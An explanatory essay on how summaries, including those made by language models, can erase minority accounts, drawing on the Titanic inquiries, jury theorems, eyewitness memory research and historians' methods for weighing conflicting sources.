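# How AI summaries of conflicting accounts lose minority testimony

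## What does it mean for a summary to erase a minority account?

A summary erases a minority account when its reader can no longer learn what was claimed, who claimed it, or that the sources disagreed. An account is what one source says happened or what one respondent thinks, and a minority account is one that few of the sources give. A divergent detail is a specific claim in one or a few accounts that the others contradict or do not mention. Multi-document summarisation, which means producing one text from several documents on the same subject, becomes difficult when the documents disagree. Judges, historians and civil servants have long done it by hand, and they now give part of the work to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text.

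The sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 is a useful case because the truth came out later. The United States Senate and a British court under Lord Mersey both held inquiries that year. The British court sat in public 37 times and examined 97 witnesses, according to the British Government's *Loss of the Steamship 'Titanic'* (1912). Some survivors described the ship breaking in two. Edward Buley, a seaman who watched from a lifeboat about 200 yards off, told the senators that he could see the after part afloat with no fore part attached. Thomas Ranger, an engine-room greaser, told the British court that the forward end seemed to break off and that the stern then came back level before it went down.

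Lord Mersey's report covers whether the Titanic broke apart in one clause, "The ship did not break in two". The clause appears in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect*, which cites only answer 14075 in the transcript. That answer came from Charles Lightoller, the second officer and the most senior officer to survive, who called the reports of a break "utterly untrue". The passage mentions no witness who had testified otherwise. The inquiry's *Findings of the Court* doesn't mention one either, and its answer on what happened to the vessel only refers back to the same description.

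For 73 years after the Titanic sank, most people believed it had gone down whole. In 1985 Robert Ballard found the wreck, with the bow section more than 650 metres from the stern (*Titanic broke in half as she sank*, 2019).

The *Titanic* researcher Bill Wormstedt reviewed the evidence of every survivor who appeared before either inquiry. In his revised count (Wormstedt 2003, *The Facts*), 14 said, correctly, that the ship broke apart, 4 said that she sank intact, and 74 did not say or did not know. (The earlier version, Encyclopedia Titanica's *The Facts*, has 13 for the break and the same 4 against.) Twelve of the 14 were crew below the rank of officer, namely seamen, quartermasters, stewards, greasers and a lookout. The other two were first-class passengers. Of the four who said she sank intact, two were ship's officers, one was a first-class passenger and one was a trimmer, who moved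 coal to the furnaces.

Most of the witnesses who addressed the point gave the losing account, but it lost because they had lower standing. An account can therefore disappear because few people gave it or because the people who gave it counted for less.

It is harder to say why the court preferred Lightoller. Wormstedt suspects that the officers feared for their careers with the White Star Line, which owned the ship, but he concedes that nobody can know. The court may also have had innocent reasons. Lightoller was a professional seaman who insisted that he had been watching closely, and Lord Mersey said in court that he found it difficult to see how the after part could have righted itself. But the court did know about the conflicting testimony. When counsel reminded Lord Mersey that many witnesses had described the stern settling back on the water, he replied that he had heard it "over and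 over again".

The tally also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. The fourteen witnesses are 15 per cent of all 92, which looks like a fringe opinion, but 78 per cent of the 18 who expressed a view. A clerk or computer that sums up the evidence by how often a claim occurs across all the documents will get 15 per cent and may well drop the claim.

### Five ways to lose an account

The *Titanic* case gives real examples of most of the ways an account can go missing. People wrote those reports, so the case is not evidence of how language models behave, but a model could lose an account in the same ways.

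The plainest form of erasure is *omission*. For example, eight neighbours describe a burglar running away, and one adds that he limped. The summary reads "Neighbours saw a man run off." Nothing in it is false, but the police lose a detail that might have identified him.

*Silent resolution* means choosing one of two contradictory claims without telling the reader that they conflict. Three drivers say that the traffic light was red, a fourth says that it was green, and the summary reads "The light was red." Lord Mersey's court did this when it found that the ship sank intact. The United States Senate Inquiry reached the same wrong conclusion but handled the conflict better. In the *Abandoning Ship* chapter of their report, the senators acknowledged "many conflicting statements" about whether the ship broke, then found that the preponderance of evidence was that she sank intact. By Wormstedt's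 count, nine witnesses had told them of a break and three had denied it, so "preponderance" cannot have meant the number of witnesses. But readers of the American report knew about the dispute and could check the testimony, which readers of the British chapter had no reason to do.

*Averaging* turns two incompatible claims into a third that nobody made. One chronicler puts the dead in a battle at 15,000 and another at 1,500, and the summary gives "around 8,000", a figure with no evidence behind it. A reader who saw that one figure was exactly ten times the other could have guessed that there was a copying error, or that one writer counted only the dead and the other counted all the army's losses.

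Testimony about the *Titanic*'s lifeboats shows how averaging conflicting accounts can fail. One survivor told the US Senate inquiry that boat No. 1 carried ten people. The seaman in charge of it reported 7 crew and 14 to 20 passengers, and the officer who loaded it estimated 22 men and 3 to 5 women. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, the mean is 20, which matches none of the three accounts. Averaging would not have cancelled out the errors either, because the senators found that even the lowest reports for every boat added up to far more people than the rescue ship *Carpathia* picked up. The British court declined to give a figure for each boat, explaining that the totals in evidence did not match the *Carpathia*'s.

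*Loss of attribution* occurs when a summary keeps a claim but omits who made it. In an inquiry into a death at a care home, the only nurse on duty says that someone had switched off the alarm. The summary reads "There were reports that the alarm was off." The reader cannot tell that the report came from the one person in a position to know, and could take it for gossip.

The newspapers of 1912 went further and attributed claims to the wrong people. Several Buffalo papers quoted the passenger Lawrence Beesley as saying that the ship seemed to break in two, although he wrote in his book that it did not. Encyclopedia Titanica's *The Titanic Break Up* traces the quotation to reporters who had blended other survivors' stories into his. The same article lists 101 survivors as witnesses to the break, mostly from press statements, and this kind of blending is a reason not to add them to Wormstedt's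 14.

A summary creates a *false consensus* when it reports agreement that the sources do not show. For example, 40 residents write to the council about closing a street to cars, of whom 25 are in favour, 10 are against, and 5 want it closed only at weekends. The summary reads "Residents welcomed the closure." Unlike an omission, this claims that the dissenters agreed.

These forms overlap, and one short sentence can contain three of them. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. For example, a longer summary may fix omission but will not help with averaging.

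### Contradiction, interpretation and silence

Whether a summary has misrepresented an account depends partly on how that account relates to the others. Two accounts contradict each other when they cannot both be true, as with "the ship broke in two" and "the ship sank intact". Many pairs only appear contradictory. Liu and Roth (2025) give two examples in their survey *Conflicts in Texts*. The web lists George Washington's occupation as both "president" and "jazz trombonist" because two men had that name, and answers about who runs Amazon Web Services differ because the answer changed in June 2024. A summary can resolve such cases by specifying the person or the date. Real contradictions are still common. Liu and Roth cite a finding by Liu and colleagues (2024) that Google searches returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions.

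Some of the conflict among the *Titanic* accounts may be only apparent. Richard Woytowich, an engineer at New York City College of Technology, argued in 2012 that the hull began to fail at the bottom, so that much of the break took place at or below the waterline and each survivor's view of it depended on where he or she was. *Marine forensics expert Richard Woytowich seeks to vindicate Titanic survivors' account* (2012) sets out the argument. If Woytowich is right, "I did not see her break" is compatible with "I saw her break", and only the stronger claim that she did not break, which Lightoller made, was false. The first-class passenger among the four said only that he did not think so. Dillon, the trimmer, answered "No" when counsel asked whether he had got the idea that the ship was breaking in two, but he also described what he took to be the after part coming up again and going down.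 A summary that says "four witnesses said that she sank intact" makes this testimony more definite than it was.

People can agree on what happened but interpret it differently. Many survivors heard a rumbling or a series of bangs as the ship went down. Lightoller thought the boilers were crashing through the bulkheads, Quartermaster Olliver thought the bulkheads themselves were giving way, and the baker Charles Joughin, who was still on board, said it was as if iron were parting. All three could be truthful about the noise, but at most one could be right about its cause, so a fair summary states the noise as fact and attributes each explanation to the witness who gave it. When people disagree on matters of taste and judgement, no underlying fact can settle the question. For example, Liu and Roth print the remark "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich", which most of the people who labelled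 it read as a complaint and a minority read as neutral.

Witnesses who don't mention a detail haven't necessarily denied it. Buley firmly described the break to the senators, but his evidence before Lord Mersey's court contains nothing about the sinking. The lookout George Symons described the break to Mersey's court but not to the senators. Each man therefore counts as a witness to the break in one inquiry's records and as silent in the other's, though what he saw had not changed. Other witnesses had different reasons for not mentioning it. J. Bruce Ismay, the line's managing director, was rowing with his back to the ship, and some who saw her go down were never asked how she sank.

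A witness's silence becomes evidence when the witness was looking, could have seen the thing, and would have mentioned it. Counsel at the British inquiry tried to establish these conditions with the third officer, Herbert Pitman, who said that he had kept his eyes on the ship from about 100 yards and would certainly have seen the stern right itself. The method was sound, but Pitman was still wrong.

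### How a language model makes a summary

To summarise a set of documents with a language model, the user puts them in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, with an instruction such as "summarise these statements in 300 words". Software splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. These steps repeat a few hundred times to produce a summary.

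The procedure does not require a table of who claimed what. Many current models generate working notes before the final text, and these may include such a table if the instruction requires one or the model happens to produce it. When the documents exceed the prompt's length limit, the software typically summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries, so a detail omitted in the first round cannot be recovered in the second.

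A model also has information from its training, which may conflict with the documents it is given. The training text of today's models describes the discovery of the Titanic's wreck many times, so giving a model the 1912 testimony and asking how the ship sank would be a poor test of how it treats conflicting witnesses.

An *extractive* summary copies sentences from the sources. An *abstractive* summary is written in new sentences, and language models produce this type unless the user asks for quotations. All five forms of loss can occur in an abstractive summary. An extractive summary can leave out a witness, or suggest agreement that was never there through a slanted choice of sentences, but it cannot invent a casualty figure halfway between two others.

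Often the documents reach the model by way of a search. *Retrieval-augmented generation* means having a model answer from documents that a program has fetched and placed in its prompt. The fetching commonly relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The program computes an embedding **q** for the question and an embedding **d** for each passage, and a common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

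similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The program passes on the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten of them. If the collection holds one passage of testimony from each of 92 survivors, 82 passages never reach the model, so an account can be lost before summarising begins. Similarity scores are also not very good at finding dissent. "The ship broke in two" and "the ship did not break in two" share a subject and nearly all their words, and their embeddings tend to be close together.

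When there are thousands of summaries to check, researchers usually use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. They might give it one witness statement and the finished summary, and ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflects the statement. These ratings are one way to measure *coverage*, the degree to which an individual account shows up in the summary. An LLM judge is cheap and doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same things as the model it is scoring.

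### Where the problem arises

A lawyer with forty witness statements may want a model to combine them into a single chronology. What happened is a matter of fact, though usually unknown, and the statement that fits least well with the others may decide the case.

Summaries of product reviews can also erase a minority account. Suppose 3 of 400 reviewers report that a heater scorched the wall. The other 397 don't contradict them, because each owns a different unit. The summary "customers find it reliable" describes the typical experience fairly but omits the scorching, which a buyer with small children would want to know about.

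In a public consultation, the accounts are mostly opinions, and an official may have tens of thousands of them to read. A response isn't false just because few people sent a similar one. Researchers have directly measured how AI summaries represent dissent in these consultations.

Historical sources are few and uneven, and they often depend on one another. Four chronicles may put a massacre in the spring and a fifth in the autumn. If the four writers all copied from the same lost annal, there is really only one source for each date. A historian would check for this before counting the chronicles, because whether the majority is usually right depends on how its members got their story.

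## When is the majority account the true one?

### Condorcet's theorem

The best-known argument for believing the majority is a theorem about group decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person has the same probability *p* of answering correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows, provided that *p* is greater than one half and that people are right or wrong independently, so that one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely.

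With five witnesses, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The multipliers 10, 5 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose which witnesses are right. At *p* = 0.7 the sum is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, so the majority of five witnesses is more likely to be right than any one of them. With twenty-five such witnesses, the probability rises to about 0.98. When *p* is below one half, adding witnesses makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At *p* = 0.4 the same formula gives 0.317, which is worse than asking one witness, and with twenty-five the figure falls to about 0.15.

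A witness's reliability depends on the question as well as the person, so a reliability of 0.4 is not necessarily a criticism of the witness. Someone who can say how many men got out of a van may be wrong more often than not about its colour under a yellow street lamp. As the Encyclopedia notes, people may be right more often than not across all the questions they face and still be right less than half the time on the confusing ones.

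The figure of 0.837 is also a forecast, made before anyone has spoken. Once the statements are in, what matters is the margin. The philosopher Christian List shows in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that, for independent and equally reliable voters, the probability that the majority is right depends only on *p* and on the difference between the two sides. From even odds, the odds in the majority's favour are

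[*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(majority − minority)

If each witness is right with probability *p* = 0.7, a split of 5 to 0 makes the majority's version 0.986 likely. A split of 3 to 2 makes it 0.7 likely, the same as one witness alone. When *p* is known, only the margin matters, so a split of 52 to 50 supports the majority's version as strongly as 2 to 0. But a 52 to 50 split is itself a strong sign that the witnesses are little better than guessing. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, infer the reliability from the vote, and in their version the size of the group matters as well as the margin.

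The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the light was red. It doesn't obviously apply to whether residents should want their street closed to cars.

### Agreement from a common cause

Witnesses who have never met can still fail to be independent if they looked through the same fog, answered the same leading question or read the same newspaper before making their statements. *Source dependence* is the degree to which several accounts share an origin or a cause of error, so that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

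Suppose that on nine nights in ten the light is good and each witness names a car's colour correctly with probability 0.8. On the tenth night a faulty lamp makes green cars look blue, and the probability drops to 0.2. Average reliability is 0.74, but on the bad nights about 80 per cent of a crowd of thousands will name the wrong colour, so the majority will almost certainly be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on combining many unreliable problem-solvers, proves that as a group grows, the probability that its majority is wrong approaches the probability that shared conditions have pushed individual reliability below one half. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) assumes that the truth affects votes only through the evidence that every juror hears. Under that assumption, extra jurors can improve the interpretation of the evidence, but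 they cannot correct misleading evidence.

For numerical estimates, such as the speed of a car, it is possible to put a price on dependence. Take *k* estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

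*m* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) credit this formula to the decision analysts Clemen and Winkler (1985), whose *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* showed how quickly additional sources lose value. Five sources with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.67, independent ones. As *k* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of sources is worth more than two independent ones.

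| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1 |

Witness statements don't come with a value for ρ, so in practice the formula gives only a rough idea of how much to discount a majority. It is even less exact for yes-or-no questions. *Odds Law* uses the same expression to describe how tightly the share of votes clusters, but also shows that a correlated majority can still converge on the truth, though more slowly, if shared conditions never push reliability below one half. Mild fog that blurs everyone's view therefore does less harm than a lamp that changes the apparent colour of the car, because the lamp can make most witnesses wrong in the same way.

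### Three copies against two dissenters

By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When a witness with reliability 0.65 supports the claim, this ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

Suppose three neighbours say a van left before midnight and two say it left after. If both versions start at even odds, and the witnesses are independent and each has a 0.65 chance of being right, two witnesses on each side cancel out and the remaining one gives the earlier time a probability of 0.65. But if the three neighbours never saw the van leave and all took the time from one man's message in a group chat, their statements count as one. There are then two witnesses for the later time and one for the earlier, so the later time has a probability of 0.65, even though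 nobody has changed their statement.

Often nobody can be sure whether the statements share a source. If there is a 50% chance that the three neighbours copied and a 50% chance that they were independent, averaging the two cases still makes the dissenters' version more likely, with a probability of about 0.59.

Partly copied reports fall between independent reports and pure copies. In the model that Shao and colleagues use, a source emits several reports, each of which may slightly distort what the source said. With reliability held at 0.65, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when their correlation is 0.3, and 1.27 when it is 0.6. In this model, the two dissenters outweigh the other three once the correlation exceeds about 0.2, a fairly low value. But counting a source only once discards evidence when its reports are not pure copies, so this correction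 can discount the majority too heavily. Historians have long had rules for spotting copied sources. Results from tests of whether language models discount such sources vary with the model and the setting.

### What silence is worth

A tally also goes wrong when it counts every witness who doesn't mention a detail as a vote against it. Suppose six people witness a robbery and one of them reports a second car. A car parked down the road is easy to miss, so suppose each witness would mention it with probability 0.1 if it was there. Witnesses can also be mistaken, so suppose each would mention it with probability 0.02 if it was not there.

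The one report of a second car multiplies the odds that it was there by 0.1/0.02 = 5. Each silent witness multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918, and five silent witnesses together multiply them by 0.653. Even odds therefore become 5 × 0.653 = 3.27 to 1, a probability of about 0.77 that there was a second car, although a vote among the witnesses would go 5 to 1 against it. Nineteen silent witnesses would be needed to cancel the one report.

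The answer depends on how noticeable the thing was and how readily people imagine it. If the second car had blocked the road, so that each witness would mention it with probability 0.8, five witnesses' silence would lower the car's probability to about 0.014. Raising the false-mention rate from 0.02 to 0.05 would lower the original 0.77 to 0.60. A count of statements doesn't include these rates, so someone has to estimate them from where the witnesses stood and what the interviewer asked. By the same reasoning, the many survivors who gave no view on whether the *Titanic* broke in two should not weigh much against those who said it did.

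### Witnesses who talk to each other

Psychologists can create and measure source dependence in the laboratory. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, shot from different angles, so that each person saw a detail the other did not. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while control pairs did not, and everyone took a memory test alone. Of the people who had discussed the event, 71 per cent reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

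Later studies have also found this effect. Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues (2019), in *Eyewitness Memory Distortion Following Co-Witness Discussion*, ran a related experiment with 486 people in ten countries, including Brazil and Japan. Pairs worked together on questions that steered them towards the details on which they conflicted, and then took a recognition test separately. All ten national samples showed the effect, and people were especially likely to adopt a partner's wrong answer when they had not disputed it during the discussion. Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2021), in *The intoxicated co-witness*, used different videos with sober and drunk pairs, and found that pairs who talked recalled more misleading details than people who recalled the event alone.

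*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) describes the same problem in real investigations. Three employees were working at the shop where Timothy McVeigh rented the truck for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One said, with some confidence, that a second man had come with him. The other two at first described nobody, but later remembered the man too. The FBI now believes that he did not exist, and the employees admitted that they had talked before investigators questioned them. Their three matching accounts probably amounted to one, from an employee who had mixed up two customers. In 2003 Swedish police put the witnesses to the murder of foreign minister Anna Lindh together in a small room, where one of them mentioned a camouflage jacket. Several then described the jacket to officers, and the description went into a national alert, but surveillance footage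 showed the killer in a grey hooded sweatshirt.

Witnesses often discuss what they saw with each other. In an Australian survey that Gabbert and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of students who had seen a crime alongside other people had discussed it with one of them. The effect of these conversations is also hard to undo. In one experiment, half the participants were told a week later that their partner might have misled them. Of these, 28 per cent still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32 per cent of those who had no warning. In the same line of research, participants correctly identified the source of borrowed details only 43 per cent of the time. Witnesses who are asked whether they copied a detail may therefore give an honest but wrong answer.

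Discussion can also help. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes experiments in which pairs of witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony because each caught some of the other's errors. But discussion can also make their agreement weaker evidence, and a reader who treats their statements as independent will overrate that agreement whether or not the statements became more accurate. Wright and colleagues gave pairs of people nearly identical picture books, one showing an accomplice in the crime and one not. After discussion, most pairs agreed, usually on the version of the person who had been more confident at the start. A minority witness with an accurate but hesitant memory may therefore have adopted the majority's account before anyone took a statement.

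### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes the minority knows something that the majority does not, and knows that it is in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use that knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

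Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because the city is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be outvoted. Suppose 60 per cent answer yes, but people predicted on average that 75 per cent would. "No" therefore gets 40 per cent against a predicted 25, so the rule picks it, which is correct. Weighting the votes by confidence does not help, because the two groups in their data were about equally sure.

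The rule can work because people's predictions take account of two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it is not. Perhaps 90 per cent of people would say it is the capital in the first world, and perhaps 60 per cent in the second. People who know these figures but not which world they live in will predict something in between, so the true answer is the one that more people give than predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the rule finds the best answer the available evidence supports.

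"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" tests a method that picks the answer more popular than respondents predicted it would be. The 490 test items covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, with reductions of 48 per cent on the capitals and 14 per cent on general knowledge. The art results show how a majority of informed people can do worse than its average member. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Every professional knew that expensive works are rare and lowered their estimate for that reason, so the same fact was counted repeatedly in the vote.

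Results for predicting future events are more modest. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) registered their plans in advance and compared the methods on American football games, the 2018 United States elections and basketball games.

| Predictions by | Majority vote right | Surprisingly popular rule right |
|---|---|---|
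| Students, football | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with top scores on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Online workers, elections | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Online workers with top scores on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball enthusiasts, basketball | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule's gains were small, at most about three percentage points, and the largest came among online workers who scored well on the politics quiz. It did worse than the majority among the unselected football students, and also among online workers who only rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics (71.8 per cent against 77.3). Lee, Danileiko and Vi had earlier reported that the rule did well over a season of football predictions by self-described experts, but they then found a coding error. After correction, the rule got 170 of 256 games right, slightly fewer than a plain majority of the same people.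 In one of their examples, 22 per cent picked the Cleveland Browns when people had expected only 20 per cent to do so, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost.

For someone working from documents, the larger problem is that the answer to the second question is usually missing. Witness statements, reviews and chronicles rarely include an estimate of what share of other people will say the same, and writers who have died can't be asked for one. A careful reader can still look for signs that a dissenter knew what others would say. A witness who says "I know that everyone else says the light was red, but I was stopped at it" shows that she knows the common version and has a reason for rejecting it, which a dissenter who seems unaware of any other version does not.

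### When to trust the count

Majority voting works well when its conditions hold. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of how to combine human and machine decisions, notes that unweighted voting performs remarkably well in many settings and that more elaborate weighting schemes rarely beat it consistently. In *Extracting the Truth From Conflicting Eyewitness Reports*, Waubert de Puiseau, Aßfalg and colleagues (2012) expect pooled reports from crime witnesses to be more accurate than single ones, though how much more accurate depends on the method.

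The majority account is probably true when the people counted all addressed the point, had a fair view of it, and gave their versions before hearing anyone else's, and when the majority is larger by more than one or two people. If any of these conditions is missing, the reader needs to find out why the accounts agree before relying on them. Even when all of them hold, the majority can be wrong. Five independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time will produce a wrong majority about one time in six, so a summary can favor the majority account but should still include the minority one.

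Of the 18 *Titanic* witnesses who expressed a view, 14 said the ship broke and 4 said it did not, a margin of ten. If each was right with probability 0.6, independently, the odds that the ship broke were 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But the survivors travelled to New York together on the *Carpathia* and had time to compare memories. If that made the margin equivalent to only two independent witnesses, the odds drop to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. On that evidence, Lord Mersey could reasonably have doubted that the ship broke, but he had no grounds for stating flatly that it did not.

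## How do historians weigh conflicting accounts?

The formulas for pooling witnesses need figures for reliability and dependence, which historians can't get from old documents. Historians instead question each document, a practice known as source criticism. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1898) sets out rules for doing this. The medievalist Marc Bloch wrote a looser and more sceptical guide during the Second World War, which was unfinished when he died in 1944. It is known in English as *The Historian's Craft*, but the account of his method here follows the French original, *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*.

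### From the document back to the witness

Langlois and Seignobos tell the historian to doubt a statement even when no other document contradicts it, and to judge statements one at a time, because an author can be right about the date of a treaty and wrong about the size of an army. Most readers instead sort authors into reliable and unreliable, then accept whatever the reliable ones wrote. Bloch says there are no good witnesses, only good and bad testimonies. He would trust a doctor more on how a patient looked than on the furniture in the sickroom, which the doctor had probably only glanced at.

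Historians begin by asking who observed the event, from where, and how soon that person wrote it down. Langlois and Seignobos think the delay matters most, and they treat memoirs written years later as second-hand documents. Even a general describing his own battle is mostly repeating his officers' reports. If the author was not present, historians have to trace the statement back from one informant to the next, and they usually can't get as far as an eyewitness.

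Historians next find out which accounts derive from others. The baron de Marbot, one of Napoleon's officers, describes in his memoirs how he crossed the flooded Danube by boat on the night of 7 May 1809 and carried off Austrian prisoners. The comte de Ségur and General Pelet tell much the same story. But Ségur had read Pelet and more or less copied him, and Pelet was a friend of Marbot's who had no doubt often heard him tell it. Bloch therefore counts the three accounts as one witness. Better evidence contradicts Marbot. The two armies' orders and march logs put the Austrian corps on the other side of the river that night, and Napoleon's letters show that the flood had not yet begun on 8 May. When Marbot asked for promotion that June, he listed his claims to it but left out this exploit.

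Langlois and Seignobos count a hundred copies of an observation as one observation, which is the extreme case of the formula for dependent sources. If nobody can tell whether two accounts are independent, they say, the historian should assume that they are not. Authors who share an interest or a prejudice may tell the same falsehood in separate documents, so Langlois and Seignobos want agreement between authors from different groups who worked under different conditions. They admit that such agreement is rare before the modern period.

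Historians also ask what motive an author had for making a claim. Authors lie for advantage, out of loyalty or vanity, to please their readers, or to improve a scene. They may also lie because the conventions of a document require it, as when the minutes of a meeting list as present people who never attended but signed later. Historians consider what the author thought he stood to gain, which may not be what a modern reader would want. Charles IX of France falsely boasted that he had organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. A reader who took this boast for a confession would believe it, assuming that nobody falsely accuses himself of a crime.

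When two statements conflict, Langlois and Seignobos forbid splitting the difference, just as no one should settle on four and a half because one person says that two and two make four and another says five. The historian rejects a suspect statement if its rival is very probably true, and draws no conclusion if both are suspect. The historian also draws no conclusion when several suspect statements agree against a single one that is not suspect, so the majority does not prevail by number alone. A claim that only one author makes should appear with the author's name, as in "Thucydides states", and never as plain fact.

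### Agreement that is too close

Everyone who fought at Waterloo knew that Napoleon lost, so Bloch would dismiss a witness who denied it. But if two witnesses described the battle in the same words, or with exactly the same details, he would conclude that one had copied the other or that both had copied a third. Two people who stand in different places and notice different things do not choose the same episodes and phrases. Langlois and Seignobos add that a few points in common between otherwise different accounts prove more than a complete match. Buley's and Ranger's accounts of the *Titanic*'s stern differ in detail but agree that the ship broke, so they support each other better than two identical accounts would.

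The pattern of agreement among accounts can also show why they agree. The historian Lea studied the trial of the Templars, a military order whose members the French king arrested in 1307. He found that knights from different houses of the order confessed to the same atrocities and blasphemies if the same inquisitor questioned them, while knights from the same house gave different confessions to different inquisitors. Confessions that described real practices should have matched by house, so Bloch concludes that the judges dictated the answers. A lawyer with forty witness statements could check in the same way whether the people who took them influenced the answers.

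Bloch argues that a few coincidences between accounts prove little, and that only a large number of matches can establish copying. His example is two saints who could be mistaken for one man recorded twice. Giovanni Colombini founded the Jesuates and died in 1367, and Ignatius of Loyola founded the Jesuits and died in 1556. Both died in Italy on 31 July, both were converted by reading the lives of earlier saints, and both of their orders were dissolved by popes called Clement. In a playful calculation, Bloch puts the chance of the shared date at 1 in 365 squared, but that is the chance of both men dying on a date named in advance. The chance that they share some date is about 1 in 365, which makes his argument stronger.

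An account that disagrees with all the others may be a discovery. When Bloch wrote, the earliest known charter in French rather than Latin dated from 1204. He imagines that someone finds one dated 1180. It might be a forgery, or scholars' earlier knowledge might have been incomplete. He would check its other features, such as whether its grammar matched the literary French of the period and whether the institutions it mentioned existed then. Scholars had often denied real things because they were surprising. Voltaire, for example, had laughed at the idea that the Egyptians worshipped animals.

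### Manuscripts are weighed, not counted

The originals of nearly all ancient texts are lost, so editors reconstruct them from copies of copies that differ. Langlois and Seignobos imagine twenty copies, eighteen with reading A and two with reading B. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the remaining one, A has a single witness, and the only question left is whether A or B is the better reading. To find out how copies are related, editors compare their mistakes. Copies with the same errors in the same places probably descend from a common ancestor, so editors can use these errors to draw a family tree of the manuscripts.

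The last twelve verses of Mark's gospel are a real example. Well over a thousand Greek manuscripts contain them. Two from the fourth century, Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus, stop earlier, where the women run from the empty tomb. Most modern editors agree with those two and mark the longer ending as a later addition, partly because its vocabulary and style differ from the rest of the book. Jerome wrote in the early fifth century that almost all Greek copies lacked the verses, so the majority may have changed sides as scribes went on copying the longer version. (He was probably repeating the historian Eusebius, so the two reports may count as one.)

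A sixteenth-century copy of a good lost manuscript is better evidence than a careless twelfth-century copy, so age alone does not settle such cases. The family tree of manuscripts can also mislead, because some scribes combined readings from several manuscripts, and their copies have no single place on the tree.

### The harder reading

Editors also need a way to choose when independent branches of the tree disagree. One old rule is to prefer the harder reading, in Latin *lectio difficilior potior*. Scribes tended to replace what puzzled them with something familiar, so the odd word is more likely to be the original. The Roman playwright Terence used the very rare word *raptio*, an abduction. Two scribes who did not understand it wrote *ratio*, a common word that gives the wrong sense. If only one other copy had survived, choosing the majority reading would have deleted Terence's word. Bloch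 tells the story to show that the two scribes could have made the same mistake independently. Shared errors therefore point to a common ancestor only when people would not easily make them on their own.

One objection to preferring the harder reading is that careless copying also produces difficult readings. For centuries editors puzzled over a meaningless passage in a letter by Seneca that contained the words *quidam et sapientiam*. The Danish scholar Madvig realised that a copyist, working from a text without spaces, had wrongly divided *quid amet* into *quidam et*. Seneca was saying that philosophy shows by its very name what it loves. Because a hard reading can be a slip like this one, editors now require it to make sense as well, and whether it does is often a matter of opinion.

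The rule also assumes that copyists always simplify. Bloch warns against assuming any such habit. In Assyrian inscriptions, the number of enemies a king had killed grew enormously from one text to the next, so the plainer version was older. But the earliest life of St George is the most fantastic, and later writers cut out one marvel after another. Difficulty also depends on the reader, since a word that puzzles a modern editor may have been ordinary to a medieval scribe.

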